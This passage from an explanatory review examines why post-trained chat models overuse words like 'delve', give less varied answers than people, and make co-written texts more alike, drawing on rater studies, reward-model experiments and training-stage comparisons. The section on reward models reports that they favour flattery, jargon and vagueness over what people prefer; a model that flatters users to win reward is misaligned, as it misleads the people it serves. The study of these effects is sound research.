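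Juzek and Ward excluded 46.8% of the raters, mostly for missing instructions hidden in the text to click a particular button. The exclusions shouldn't have created the preference, since they didn't depend on which version a rater liked. But they make the remaining raters less like real annotators, who often work in a hurry. According to the Reuters Institute's *How AI-generated prose diverges from human writing and why it matters*, companies paid such workers under $2 an hour, while these raters earned about $15. Juzek and Ward suspect that hurried raters treat certain words as a sign of quality. If so, the study may have excluded the raters most likely to do this.

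The statistics are a bigger problem. Their main test treats all 4,039 ratings as independent, although about 213 people produced them by judging the same 30 pairs. They also ran a regression that allows for differences between people and between pairs, but they report its significance against 0% rather than 50%. The regression's standard error works out at about 1.6 percentage points, which puts 52.4% only 1.5 standard errors above an even split. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 13% of the time.

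Raters also tended to prefer the version without "nuanced", the word that had risen most. They chose the word-heavy version only 46.6% of the time when it contained "nuanced", compared with 54.5% for the other pairs. Juzek and Ward suggest that "nuanced" may have stood out to raters, as "delve" had. This could be because people had come to associate it with chatbots, in which case Meta's raters might have liked it earlier. But the experiment doesn't directly support the idea that raters made "nuanced" so common.

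### Do the words come from annotators' dialects?

If raters do prefer these words, the reason could be haste or, as Juzek and Ward also mention, age. Annotators tend to be young, and almost all the words were already becoming more common before ChatGPT. The best-known explanation is dialect. In 2024, the journalist Alex Hern suggested in The Guardian that "delve" is common in Nigerian English and that chatbots picked it up from annotators in Africa.

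Juzek and Ward looked for their 21 words in the International Corpus of English, a set of collections from different countries, and found no variety of English in which the words were especially common. Most of these collections have only about a million words, so the search could easily have missed a difference in the use of a rare word.

Chooi (2026), in *Stylistic Transfer from Annotator Communities to Large Language Models*, compared Meta models released before and after workers in Nigeria lost access to Remotasks, Scale AI's annotation platform, in March 2024. Llama 2 came out eight months before the change, and Llama 3.1 four months after. Chooi gave the base and chat versions of both models the same prompts, then compared how often each pair of neighbouring words appeared in their answers and in collections of Nigerian and US English. This gave a distance for each comparison, from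 0 (identical frequencies) to 1 (no pairs in common).

| Model | Distance from Nigerian English | Distance from US English | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 base | 0.6913 | 0.7062 | 0.0149 |
| Llama 2 chat | 0.6946 | 0.7128 | 0.0182 |
| Llama 3.1 base | 0.6915 | 0.7064 | 0.0149 |
| Llama 3.1 chat | 0.7091 | 0.7224 | 0.0133 |

The difference grew after post-training in Llama 2 and shrank in Llama 3.1. Chooi concludes that Llama 2 moved towards Nigerian English and Llama 3.1 moved away from it. This is true only relative to US English, because post-training moved both models further from both varieties. The changes in the last column are also tiny. The base models were already closer to the Nigerian collection, which suggests that the two collections differ in more than dialect. Chooi acknowledges that they cover different kinds of text.

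One difference does fit the hypothesis. The Llama 2 chat model tended to write "it is" where Llama 3.1 wrote "it's", and formal written English in Nigeria tends to avoid contractions. But Meta could have changed its example responses between the two models, which would also affect how formally the models write. Chooi's claim that Meta used Nigerian annotators is an inference based on Scale AI's wide use in the industry and Meta's later purchase of 49% of the company.

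The counts for "delve" are too small to support a firm conclusion. Chooi found the word in 5 of about 400,000 word pairs from Nigeria and 22 of 7 million from the United States, so the Nigerian rate was about four times as high. The count rose from 1 to 7 between the Llama 2 base and chat models, and from 2 to 12 for Llama 3.1. Llama 3.1 used "delve" the most, although it probably had no Nigerian annotators.

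### How a small preference could grow

Even a real preference of 52.4% seems too weak to make a word ten times as common. But preference training doesn't aim to match how often raters choose each kind of response. It makes the responses they prefer more likely, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. If β is the strength of this penalty, the best possible model under the standard method satisfies

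new odds = old odds × e^(d/β)

where d is the difference in reward between two versions of a response. The usual way to turn choices into rewards takes the logarithm of the raters' odds, so here d is ln(0.524/0.476), or about 0.096.

With a β of 1, the odds of the word-heavy version rise by only 10%. With a β of 0.1 they rise to 2.6 times their old value, and with 0.02 to about 120 times. If the original model wrote the word-heavy version 1% of the time, the trained model would write it about 1.1%, 2.6% or 55% of the time, respectively. This calculation assumes that the two versions are otherwise equally good and that training reaches its optimum. Real training is messier, but a favoured word can receive the same small bonus in thousands of unrelated responses, whereas the correct facts differ from one prompt to the next.

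Raters who compare responses in pairs can also miss the problem of repetition. A rater might like one "rather than" in a short answer, but would not see that the model uses the phrase in every answer. Zamaraeva and colleagues conjecture that this is why models overuse such contrasts.

### What reward models prefer

Asking people to rate every response would be slow and expensive, so developers often train a reward model to predict which responses people would choose, then use its scores to train the chatbot. This can amplify a small preference further.

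In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested for this with five surface features: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery of the user and vagueness. They had GPT-4o rewrite answers to strengthen one feature while changing as little else as possible, and had three people judge each of 100 pairs per feature. Across the five features, the models' preferences conflicted with the majority human preference in 39.4% of cases. For jargon and vagueness, four widely used kinds of reward model disagreed with people more than half the time. People and reward models agreed much more often about lists, which both tended to like.

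All four reward models were trained on the same preference data, so Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 examples from it. When only one of two responses contained a list, people had chosen the one with the list 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%, a preference about as weak as the one Juzek and Ward found. For at least these two features, the reward models could have learned the preference from their data and then exaggerated it. The link is less clear for the other three features. The rewritten answers may also have contained more jargon than most responses in the training data, which would help explain why people disliked those answers.

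The researchers then trained the reward models on extra examples in which the response with the unwanted feature was rejected. The models' disagreement with people fell by 17.1 percentage points for jargon and 22.8 for vagueness, but rose slightly for lists and flattery. So a reward model's preferences depend on its training data, although extra examples might correct a bias whatever its source.

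Some reward models also favour the constructions that readers complain about. Peng and colleagues took answers that made an unnecessary contrast using the Mandarin for "not X, but Y" and changed the order to "Y, not X". Excluding ties, three of five reward models scored the original higher in 68% to 77% of comparisons. A fourth favoured the original less strongly, and the fifth favoured the new order. In one answer, a model wrote that Lionel Messi's World Cup title was not about finally winning, though nobody had suggested it was. Another model, acting as a judge, called the sentence "slightly odd logically" but still preferred it.

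Instructions can also encourage contrasts. Zamaraeva and colleagues used an existing dataset of responses from models that were randomly told to be helpful, honest or something similar. Telling a model to be honest made it use "rather than" more, possibly because phrases like "a hypothesis rather than a tested mechanism" sound careful.

The evidence from training is mixed. Peng and colleagues found that the Mandarin contrast became more common after supervised fine-tuning in all five open model families, and rose again after preference training in the two families where they could check. But ten of the twelve open models still used it less than people did, while all five commercial models used it more. Zamaraeva and colleagues found no consistent rise in "rather than" during the post-training of Tülu 3, an open model with published training data. Open training methods therefore don't seem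 strong enough to produce the habits of commercial chatbots.

### How ChatGPT came to mention goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a case in which a company could inspect its own training. After the release of GPT-5.1, ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175%, mostly in metaphors. ChatGPT then had an optional "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5% of its responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. Nerdy responses averaged about 78 times as many mentions as other responses.

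OpenAI traced its models' habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins to a reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality. In 76.2% of the datasets it checked, the reward gave higher scores to responses with "goblin" or "gremlin" than to other responses to the same task. OpenAI applied the reward only to the Nerdy personality, but mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in responses without that personality. It also found many examples with these words in the data for supervised fine-tuning. Developers often reuse a model's responses as examples for later training, so fine-tuning can spread a habit that began with a reward.

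This is the clearest known case of a reward making a word more common. OpenAI didn't report retraining the same model without the reward, which would have been a stronger test, but the word's concentration in one personality is hard to explain otherwise. The case also shows that a badly designed reward, rather than people's tastes, can make a model favour a word.

### Are some genres over-represented in the training data?

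A rival explanation is that models learned these habits from particular kinds of text. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) suggests that "not X but Y" comes partly from advertising copy and motivational posts, which are plentiful on the web, and that preference training then reinforces it. The paper acknowledges that this is an inference, since it doesn't compare base and chat models. Freeburg similarly argues that models learn to use em dashes from text in Markdown, a simple system for marking headings and lists. In a comparison of base and chat models, the tendency was present before preference training.

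The same could happen on a smaller scale during fine-tuning. According to *Chunky Post-Training* (2026), 85% of the roughly 2,000 uses of "elucidate" in Tülu 3's post-training data come from a single coding dataset. Tülu 3 often writes unrequested code when a prompt uses elaborate language. This shows how one narrow dataset can give a model an odd habit, though the habit here isn't overusing a word.

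The table shows which observations each account can explain on its own.

| Observation | Genres in pretraining data | Example responses | Raters and rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama's chat model uses favoured words far more than its base model | No | Yes | Yes |
| Reward models favour jargon and some contrasts | No | No | Yes |
| The Mandarin contrast rises after supervised fine-tuning | No | Yes | No |
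| The tendency to use em dashes exists before preference training | Yes | Possibly | No |
| "Goblin" is concentrated in one personality | No | Possibly | Yes |
| GPT-6 Sol uses "rather than" far more than GPT-4o | Possibly | Yes | Yes |

The genre account works better combined with the others. Post-training could make one of a base model's many styles the default, so that words from brochures or novels appear in scientific abstracts. The model would then learn the words in pretraining, and post-training would determine how often and where it uses them.

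Peng and colleagues propose separating the remaining causes by training copies of one model on the same examples and prompts, changing only whether the preferred responses contain the construction. Outside researchers could run this experiment on open models, but only the companies that make the most widely used chatbots could run it with those chatbots' training data.

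## Why do chat models give less varied answers than people?

Post-training concentrates a model's probability on a few of the answers it could give. Much of the loss of variety comes from training the model to imitate a narrow set of example responses, and preference training often adds to it. Some of the lost answers were bad, and a suitable prompt can bring back some of the others.

### Similar answers within and across models

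In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) had each of 25 models answer 100 open-ended requests, of the kind people send to chatbots, 50 times per request. A program turned each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then compared the lists. The resulting scores range from close to 0 for unrelated answers to close to 1 for answers with the same meaning.

The average similarity score for answers by the same model was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Different models also gave similar answers, with average scores between 0.71 and 0.82. Two Qwen models answered a request for a motto with the same line: "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

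These scores are hard to interpret without knowing how similar people's answers would be. Answers to unrelated requests scored only 0.1 to 0.2, but two answers to the same request share a topic and usually a format. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) looked at pairs of answers that gave clearly different ideas for the same request. These pairs typically scored 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them scored above 0.8, depending on how the researchers distinguished ideas. In the original study, about 61% of pairs scored above 0.8 even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. So the models seem to repeat ideas, but less than the raw scores suggest.

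The best-known example in *Artificial Hivemind* is a request for a metaphor about time. Most answers seemed to compare time to either a river or a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues had a model label each comparison. A river appeared in 90.2% of answers from 43 of the original models and 80.5% of answers from 15 newer ones, while weaving appeared in only 3.3% and 13.6%, respectively.

But people have compared time to a river since Heraclitus. If 80% of people would do so when asked, the newer models use the comparison about as often as people do. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online, but suspected that language models had written most of them.

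Other tasks allow a comparison with people. Most of the small chat models that Skobelev and colleagues tested gave less varied survey answers than people did. Nieth and colleagues found that model texts varied less than human texts in four of five registers.

### Names, numbers and poems

Repetition is easier to count in the names of fictional characters. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, had 20 models write stories in four languages. With an ordinary prompt, two characters picked at random from a model's stories had the same first name 7.3% of the time on average, about as often as if the model had chosen among 14 equally common names. Elara and Elias were among the recurring names.

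Banning the most common names mostly led the models to repeat other names instead. The share of names that appear in official registers also fell by more than half.

In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) asked base and chat versions of Llama 3.1 for a random whole number from 0 to 10. Each number should come up about 9% of the time. The base models came fairly close to this, while Meta's chat models answered "7" most of the time. "7" was also the base models' most common answer, and people favour it too when asked for a random number, so post-training seems to have exaggerated a human habit.

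When the models wrote ten numbers in a row, the chat models most often repeated none, although a random sequence usually contains about three repeats. People also tend to avoid repeats when they try to be random. West and Potts compared the models with true randomness, so their results don't show whether the base or chat models were closer to people.

The chat models had become more predictable than the base models. In rock paper scissors, the models played against a program that knew their probabilities and chose the move that beat their most likely one. A player who chose at random would lose a third of the rounds. The larger base model lost 49%, and Meta's chat version of it lost 67%.

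West and Potts also had people judge four-line poems by the base model and two chat models. The base model wrote the most original poem on all four topics, but never the most pleasant. The judges' overall preferences correlated more with pleasantness (rank correlation 0.34) than with originality (−0.08). Four topics are too few to establish much about poetry. But if the raters who help train chat models have similar tastes, preference training would favour pleasant, conventional poems.

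### What preference training aims for

Preference training usually combines a reward with a penalty for moving away from the original model, also called the reference model. Write π₀(y) for the reference model's probability of a response y, π(y) for the trained model's probability, and R(y) for the reward. Training tries to maximise

Σ π(y) R(y) − β Σ π(y) ln [π(y)/π₀(y)]

The first sum is the average reward. The second is the KL divergence from the trained model to the reference model, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

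To find the maximum, imagine moving a tiny amount of probability from one response to another. Adding probability to response y changes the total at a rate of

R(y) − β ln [π(y)/π₀(y)] − β

If this rate were higher for one response than for another, moving some probability to it would raise the total. At the optimum, the rate must therefore be the same for every response. This means that ln [π(y)/π₀(y)] equals R(y)/β plus a constant, so

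π(y) ∝ π₀(y) × e^(R(y)/β)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and the probabilities still need rescaling to add up to 1. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) includes a more formal version of this proof. Dividing the result for one response by the result for another gives the odds formula that the previous section applied to favoured words.

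If raters like all three letter openings equally, the rewards cancel out and the split stays at 60/30/10. So preference training doesn't have to reduce variety. But it can amplify small differences in reward, as with favoured words.

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two responses that start out equally likely, one with a reward 0.1 higher. With a β of 0.001, which the paper describes as common, the optimum makes the higher-reward response more than 10⁴³ times as likely as the other. A tiny difference in score can therefore decide which answer the model gives, even if people consider several answers about equally good.

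Reward models may well produce such differences. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers, and found that reward models' scores agreed less with people's ratings when the answers were similar in quality. Some of this drop in agreement is unavoidable, because any score tracks quality less closely when quality hardly varies.

Researchers disagree about how to describe the underlying problem. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes it to maximising the average reward. If one response scores highest, a model gets the best average by always giving that response, and the KL penalty only counteracts this tendency.

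*Whatever Remains Must Be True* attributes the lack of variety to the direction of the KL divergence between a model and its target. Pretraining heavily penalises a model for leaving out things that people write. Preference training uses the reverse direction, which penalises omissions much less, so a model might settle on a few likely responses. GX-Chen and colleagues argue that this happens only if a model is too simple to match its target. They think language models are flexible enough to match it in either direction, and that the target itself is concentrated on too few responses.

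GX-Chen and colleagues also have a different standard for variety. They want every good answer to be likely, so they count it as a failure if a good answer stays rare. This makes sense for a developer who wants a model to find unusual solutions, but a model that imitates the letter writers should keep "Hello there" at 10%. Their proposed method would raise the rewards of rare good answers until all good answers were equally likely. Each opening would then have a third of the probability, which is more varied than the letter writers.

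### When raters prefer typical answers

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, suggest that raters systematically favour typical text. Psychologists have found that people tend to like what is familiar and easy to process. If raters do too, the reward contains a bonus for responses that the reference model already considers likely:

R(y) = quality(y) + α ln π₀(y)

where α is the strength of the typicality bias. Putting this reward into the formula for the optimum gives

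π(y) ∝ π₀(y)^(1 + α/β) × e^(quality(y)/β)

For responses of equal quality, the last factor is the same and cancels, so training raises the original probabilities to the power 1 + α/β. If α equals β, the power is 2. The squares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 are 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01, which add up to 0.46. Dividing each by 0.46 gives 78%, 20% and 2%, the same split as a temperature of 0.5. The table shows other values.

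| α/β | Power | "Dear" / "Hi" / "Hello there" | Effective number of choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 60 / 30 / 10 | 2.2 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 70 / 25 / 5 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 2 | 78 / 20 / 2 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 5 | 97 / 3 / 0 | 1.1 |

For longer texts, this differs from lowering the temperature because the power applies to whole responses. In the earlier example, the "Dear" letters split evenly among three continuations, while the "Hi" letters all continue in the same way. If the "Hello there" letters are also all alike, a power of 2 raises the share of "Hi" letters from 30% to 41% and lowers the share of "Dear" letters from 60% to 55%.

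Zhang and colleagues looked for the bias in HelpSteer, a public collection of rated responses. They compared 6,874 pairs of responses, where both responses in a pair answered the same prompt and were rated equally correct. Raters tended to consider a response more helpful if a base model gave it a higher probability. The estimated α was 0.57 ± 0.07 using one base model and 0.65 ± 0.07 using another.

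This is decent evidence that raters prefer more predictable text, but it is less clear why. Two equally correct responses can differ in how well they are written, and clumsy text is also improbable, so α may partly measure writing quality.

The size of the effect is uncertain too. The researchers measured typicality per token, but the formula uses the log probability of the whole response. If a 100-token response gets a bonus of 0.57 times its average log probability per token, the equivalent α for the whole response is 0.0057. The power would then be 1.06 with a β of 0.1, which hardly changes anything, and 1.57 with a β of 0.01.

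Typicality bias also can't explain every kind of repetition, because it only strengthens answers that were already common. It fits the number 7 and probably the river, but not Elara, since such names are far more common in models' stories than in people's. It is a poor explanation of words like "delve" for the same reason. A study by Hamilton and Mimno, cited by Mozo Quesada and colleagues, traced one open model's repeated use of lighthouses and the name Elias to 3,053 stories in its post-training data.

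The timing of the loss is another problem for the theory. Zhang and colleagues had different versions of Tülu 3 70B continue poems, and scored how much the continuations varied in meaning. The score fell from 45.4% for the base model to 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning, and then to 10.8% after preference training. So about 70% of the loss happened before preference training. Raters' tastes could have contributed to this part only indirectly, for instance if other chat models wrote some of the responses used for fine-tuning.

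### Where Olmo 3 loses its variety

Olmo 3 is well suited to studying this because its developers released versions from every stage of training. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, compared 13 versions with 7 billion parameters on 15 tasks, including summaries, stories, mathematics and questions about values. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt and measured how much the answers differed in meaning.

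The Think version reasons before it answers, and the Instruct version answers directly. The developers made the RL-Zero versions by applying reinforcement learning to the base model without supervised fine-tuning or preference training. The table shows the average change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's variety.

| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Variety kept |
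|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | −7% | 93% |

The example responses probably explain the large loss of variety at the first stage. Think learned from about 2.3 million examples written by just two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Under the argument for reproduction, a model trained to predict those examples should end up with roughly the variety of the two models that wrote them.

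The Instruct version supports this explanation. Its developers started from the supervised fine-tuned Think version, which had 38% of the base model's variety, and trained it on examples from a wider range of sources. This raised the figure to 62%. Supervised fine-tuning can therefore increase variety as well as reduce it, as Skobelev and colleagues also found when they used human answers. Preference training then removed much more variety from Instruct than from Think, perhaps because Think had little left.

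RL-Zero's 93% is surprising because its developers used no KL penalty, and reinforcement learning without one should, in theory, eventually produce the most concentrated answers of all. Training probably stopped well short of that point. An automatic judge preferred the RL-Zero models' stories to the base model's only about half the time, so training seems to have hardly changed how they wrote stories. They were also less reliable than Think, solving 50% to 61% of a set of school mathematics problems on the first try, compared with 93% for Think.

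On story prompts, Think scored higher than the base model for varied wording (0.80 versus 0.23) but lower for varied meaning (0.20 versus 0.54). Part of the difference in wording may come from the base model getting stuck repeating itself within a text, which lowers its wording score. The researchers sampled at a temperature of 0.6, which makes such loops more likely. Still, someone comparing two of Think's stories could find few shared phrases and miss how similar the stories were.

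Karouzos and colleagues also tested Think without letting it reason before it answered. Its accuracy fell on many tasks, but its answers became more varied on almost none of them. This suggests that the loss of variety comes from what the model learned in training, not from the reasoning step.

### Were the lost answers worth keeping?

Less variety can be an improvement. When asked for the capital of Australia, a base model might answer Canberra, answer Sydney, or respond with another question. A chat model that always answers Canberra is less varied but more useful. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) argue in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* that much of the apparent loss of variety comes from removing bad answers and merging several answers into one.

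Suppose 60% of people want to ban cars from their town centre and 40% don't. A model that matched this split would argue for the ban in 60% of its answers and against it in the rest. A chat model might instead give both sides every time. Its answers would all be alike, but each would cover more opinions than most people's answers do.

Karouzos and colleagues tested whether the loss of variety comes from removing bad answers, using six tasks where a program can check the result. They measured variety among all the answers and then among only the correct ones. If post-training had removed only errors, the correct answers would be as varied as before. The table shows how much of the loss remained among the correct answers.

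| Task | Share of the loss that remained |
|---|---|
| Following precise instructions, such as a required format | 83% |
| Mathematics (three sets of problems) | 57–64% |
| Programming (MBPP) | 38% |
| Programming (HumanEval) | under 10% |

Lake and colleagues are therefore right about a large part of the loss of variety, but how large a part depends on the task. Even the HumanEval figure depends on how one measures variety. When Karouzos and colleagues compared the structure of the programs, Think's correct solutions were still more alike than the base model's.

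This test can't show whether a model has merged several answers into one. Testing for that would require questions on which people disagree. On a set of these, Think lost 78% of the base model's variety in meaning, though its answers still often contradicted one another. Instruct's answers contradicted one another less. Merging could explain this, but so could always taking the same side. Distinguishing the two requires labeling each answer "yes", "no" or "both", as Lake and colleagues had a model do.

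The objection doesn't hold for tasks like choosing a name or a random number, where the missing answers were as good as the ones that remained. Elara is no more correct than any other name for a character, and a writer can't merge fourteen names into one.

### What brings the variety back

Zhang and colleagues found that changing the prompt can restore some of the variety. In their method, Verbalized Sampling, a user asks for five jokes about coffee and the probability of each, instead of asking for one joke. The idea is that a chat model asked for one joke gives a very typical one, but the typical answer to a request for a range of jokes is a varied list.

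With Tülu 3 after preference training, this method kept 66.8% of the base model's variety in poems, while ordinary requests kept 23.8%. Across several chat models, it made creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied. People also noticed the difference. The table shows their ratings of pairs of texts, from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

| Task | One at a time | A list of five | A list of five with probabilities |
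|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, asking for a list gave almost all the benefit. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) similarly found that Verbalized Sampling did about as well as asking for all the answers to a question, or slightly worse. The probabilities seem to have helped more with poems and stories.

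Answers that a model lists together vary in a different way from answers given by separate people. If five people each wrote a letter, about three would open with "Dear", but a model asked for five openings would probably list five different ones, because each new item depends on those already in the list. Reproducing the 60/30/10 split would require accurate probabilities for the openings and a program that picks one at random using those probabilities.

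The stated probabilities can be fairly accurate. When Zhang and colleagues asked Claude 4 Sonnet to name US states and give a probability for each, its probabilities were close to the states' frequencies in a large collection of training text (KL divergence 0.12). When simply asked to name a state, models kept giving the same few, such as California and Texas.

Letting the model make the random choice works less well. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports on a model that produced the digit 3 in 94.5% of 200 runs, far from the proportions it was supposed to follow.

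Mozo Quesada and colleagues combined lists with a program that counts how often each name has been used. A model writes a story with gaps for the names, then suggests five sets of names with probabilities. The program chooses one set, penalizing names that the model has already used often. The chance that two characters share a name fell from 7.3% to 0.4%. Most of this drop came from writing the story first and asking for several sets of names, even without the penalty. A rate of 0.4% isn't necessarily closer to the rate in human fiction, though, since real names also repeat.

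Simpler changes to a prompt have mixed results. Schaeffer and colleagues asked models for metaphors that avoid clichés, or that differ from what most models would write. With the most effective wordings, the most common idea's share of classifiable answers fell from 48% to about 35%. But the number of different ideas didn't clearly increase, and more answers couldn't be classified.

Developers can also try to preserve variety during training. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes several methods, including DivPO, which selects responses that are both good and rare, and CRPO, which rewards novelty and surprise. Either could produce more variety than people do if developers applied it too strongly. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* proposes a target that removes wrong answers but keeps the correct ones in their original proportions, which is closer to faithful sampling.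 If "Hello there" were a mistake, the target for the letters would be 67/33/0.

The success of prompts suggests that much of the variety is still in the chat model. A prompt that only asks for several jokes doesn't supply any new ones, so the model must already have been able to write them. Post-training mostly changed which joke it gives when asked for one. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that changes after training can't solve the problem on their own, but the change they tested was turning off reasoning, which doesn't ask for alternatives. Zhang and colleagues' results give more reason for optimism, although even their method left about a third of the base model's variety in poems missing. Their score also measures only how much the poems differ from one another, so it can't show whether they are the kind the base model would have written.

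## What happens to a person's text when a model helps to write it?

Chat models give less varied answers than people do, and this makes the texts of people who write with them somewhat more alike. A model's help also tends to make a text less like what people write on their own.

People who use chatbots may differ from people who don't in skill, haste or interest in the subject, so comparing their texts can't show what the chatbot changed. In an experiment, researchers decide at random who gets help, which makes the groups similar on average. They can also have the author and a model each revise the same draft, then compare the two versions.

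### Suggestions and ideas from a model

For *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, Padmakumar and He (2023) hired 38 freelance writers to write 300 argumentative essays on ten topics. The writers wrote a third of the essays alone, a third with OpenAI's base model GPT-3, and a third with InstructGPT, which OpenAI had also trained on human feedback. When a writer pressed a key, the model offered five ways to continue the text. The table shows how much the essays' main points overlapped in wording, on a scale from 0 to 1, and what share of those points were distinct.

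| Setting | Text from the model | Overlap between essays | Distinct main points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | none | 0.154 | 94% |
| With GPT-3 | 36% | 0.158 | 93% |
| With InstructGPT | 32% | 0.166 | 88% |

Only InstructGPT made the essays significantly more alike, although the writers took about as much text from GPT-3 as from InstructGPT. InstructGPT's five suggestions also resembled one another more than GPT-3's did. The writers' own phrases were about as varied as before, so the loss of variety came mainly from the text the model supplied. Both models are long obsolete and the effect was small, but the result fits the evidence that post-training reduces variety.

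A model can also narrow what people write by supplying only the idea. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story. They randomly offered each writer no help, one three-sentence idea from GPT-4, or up to five ideas. Another 600 people rated the stories without knowing who had been offered help. Access to one idea raised novelty ratings by 5.4%, and access to five raised them by 8.1%. Usefulness ratings, which included how publishable a story seemed, rose by 3.7% and 9.0%, respectively. The writers who scored lowest on a separate creativity test gained the most.

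To measure how alike the stories were, Doshi and Hauser turned each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text's content, as Jiang and colleagues did with chatbots' answers. One can picture each list as an arrow in a space with as many dimensions as the list has numbers. Cosine similarity measures how closely two arrows, a and b, point the same way:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

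The cosine similarity of the short lists (3, 4) and (4, 3) is (3 × 4 + 4 × 3) / (5 × 5), or 0.96. For (3, 4) and (−4, 3), which are at right angles, it is 0. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, and any one of them usually has no clear meaning.

Offering a writer one idea raised the story's similarity to the average of the other stories in its group by 0.87 points on a scale up to 100. Offering five raised it by 0.72. These changes are small, but the scores of unaided stories covered a range of only 8.1 points, and the changes equal 10.7% and 8.9% of that range. GPT-4 is now an old model, and current ones might have a larger or smaller effect. But the conflict of interest that Doshi and Hauser describe doesn't depend on the model. A writer benefits from a good idea even if many others have received a similar one, while readers as a group get less variety.

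### Indian and American writers

Using the same model can also make the writing of people from different cultures less distinct. For *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) recruited 60 people in India and 58 in the United States. Each wrote four short texts in English, about a favourite food, a public figure, a festival and a request for leave from work. Some, chosen at random, saw suggestions from GPT-4o, also an old model now, as they typed.

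The average similarity between an Indian and an American text on the same topic was 0.48 without suggestions and 0.54 with them, an increase of 0.44 standard deviations. The significance test treats 6,960 pairs of texts as independent, although only 118 people wrote the texts, so the result is less certain than it looks.

Similarity alone can't show which group's writing moved towards the other's, so the researchers compared aided texts from each country with unaided texts from the other. Suggestions moved the Indian texts towards unaided American writing by 0.22 standard deviations, and the American texts towards unaided Indian writing by 0.12. The Indian participants' heavier use of the model may explain part of this difference, since the model supplied 53% of their text and 42% of the Americans'.

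The model's suggestions favoured Western examples. Its first suggestion was always pizza or sushi for the food and Christmas for the festival. Three Indian participants chose sushi when they had the model's help, and none did without it. People who wrote about Diwali without help often described its religious meaning and rituals, while those who had help tended to mention sweets, gifts and family gatherings.

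The texts also became harder to tell apart when they contained few such details. A classifier identified the writer's country from 82.9% of unaided requests for leave, but from only 60% of aided ones. Corrected grammar doesn't seem to explain this, because the suggestions reduced errors by about the same amount in both countries.

### Letting the model write the essay

People in these trials mostly received short suggestions, but many people now ask a chatbot for a whole text. In a 2026 trial, researchers asked 100 native English speakers in the United States to write about whether money leads to happiness, and gave a randomly chosen group access to a model. They then divided those with access into light users, who only asked the model for information or advice, and heavy users, who relied on it to write the essay.

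GPT-4o classified each essay as for, against or neutral. The share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among heavy users than among people who wrote without a model. This is a relative increase, so if 40% of the unaided essays were neutral, about 68% of the heavy users' essays would be.

The researchers assigned access at random, but the participants chose how heavily to use the model. People with no firm opinion about money may have been more willing to let it write for them. Suppose half the participants have no firm opinion, and 60% of these would write a neutral essay without help, compared with 20% of the others. Then 40% of the unaided group's essays would be neutral. If only people without a firm opinion became heavy users and the model had no effect, 60% of the heavy users' essays would still be neutral, a relative increase of 50% over the unaided group. Comparing everyone who had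 access with everyone who didn't would avoid this problem.

Choice is a less convincing explanation for the other differences. Heavy users' essays had about half as many pronouns as unaided essays. On a map of the essays' embeddings, the heavy users' essays formed a tight cluster in an area that contained no unaided essays. The light users' essays were spread out much like the unaided ones. Random assignment should have put many people who would have used the model heavily in the group without one. If such people wrote this way anyway, some unaided essays should have appeared in the same area as the heavy users' essays.

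The map can't show much more than this. The researchers drew it using t-SNE, which reduced each embedding from hundreds of numbers to two. This method is designed to keep close neighbours together, but it can distort larger distances and the sizes of clusters. So the size of a cluster doesn't reliably show how similar its essays are, nor does the gap between two groups show how different they are.

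Heavy users found their essays less creative and less in their own voice, yet they were about as satisfied as people who had written alone. If this is typical, people may keep using a model heavily even when they notice that the result doesn't sound like them.

### Revising a finished draft

The same researchers also tested how models change a person's draft. They used 86 essays about self-driving cars from a dataset collected in 2021, before ChatGPT. The writers had revised their own drafts after getting feedback from an expert. The researchers gave the original drafts to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku, with and without the same feedback. Because each essay had both human and model revisions, differences between writers can't explain the results.

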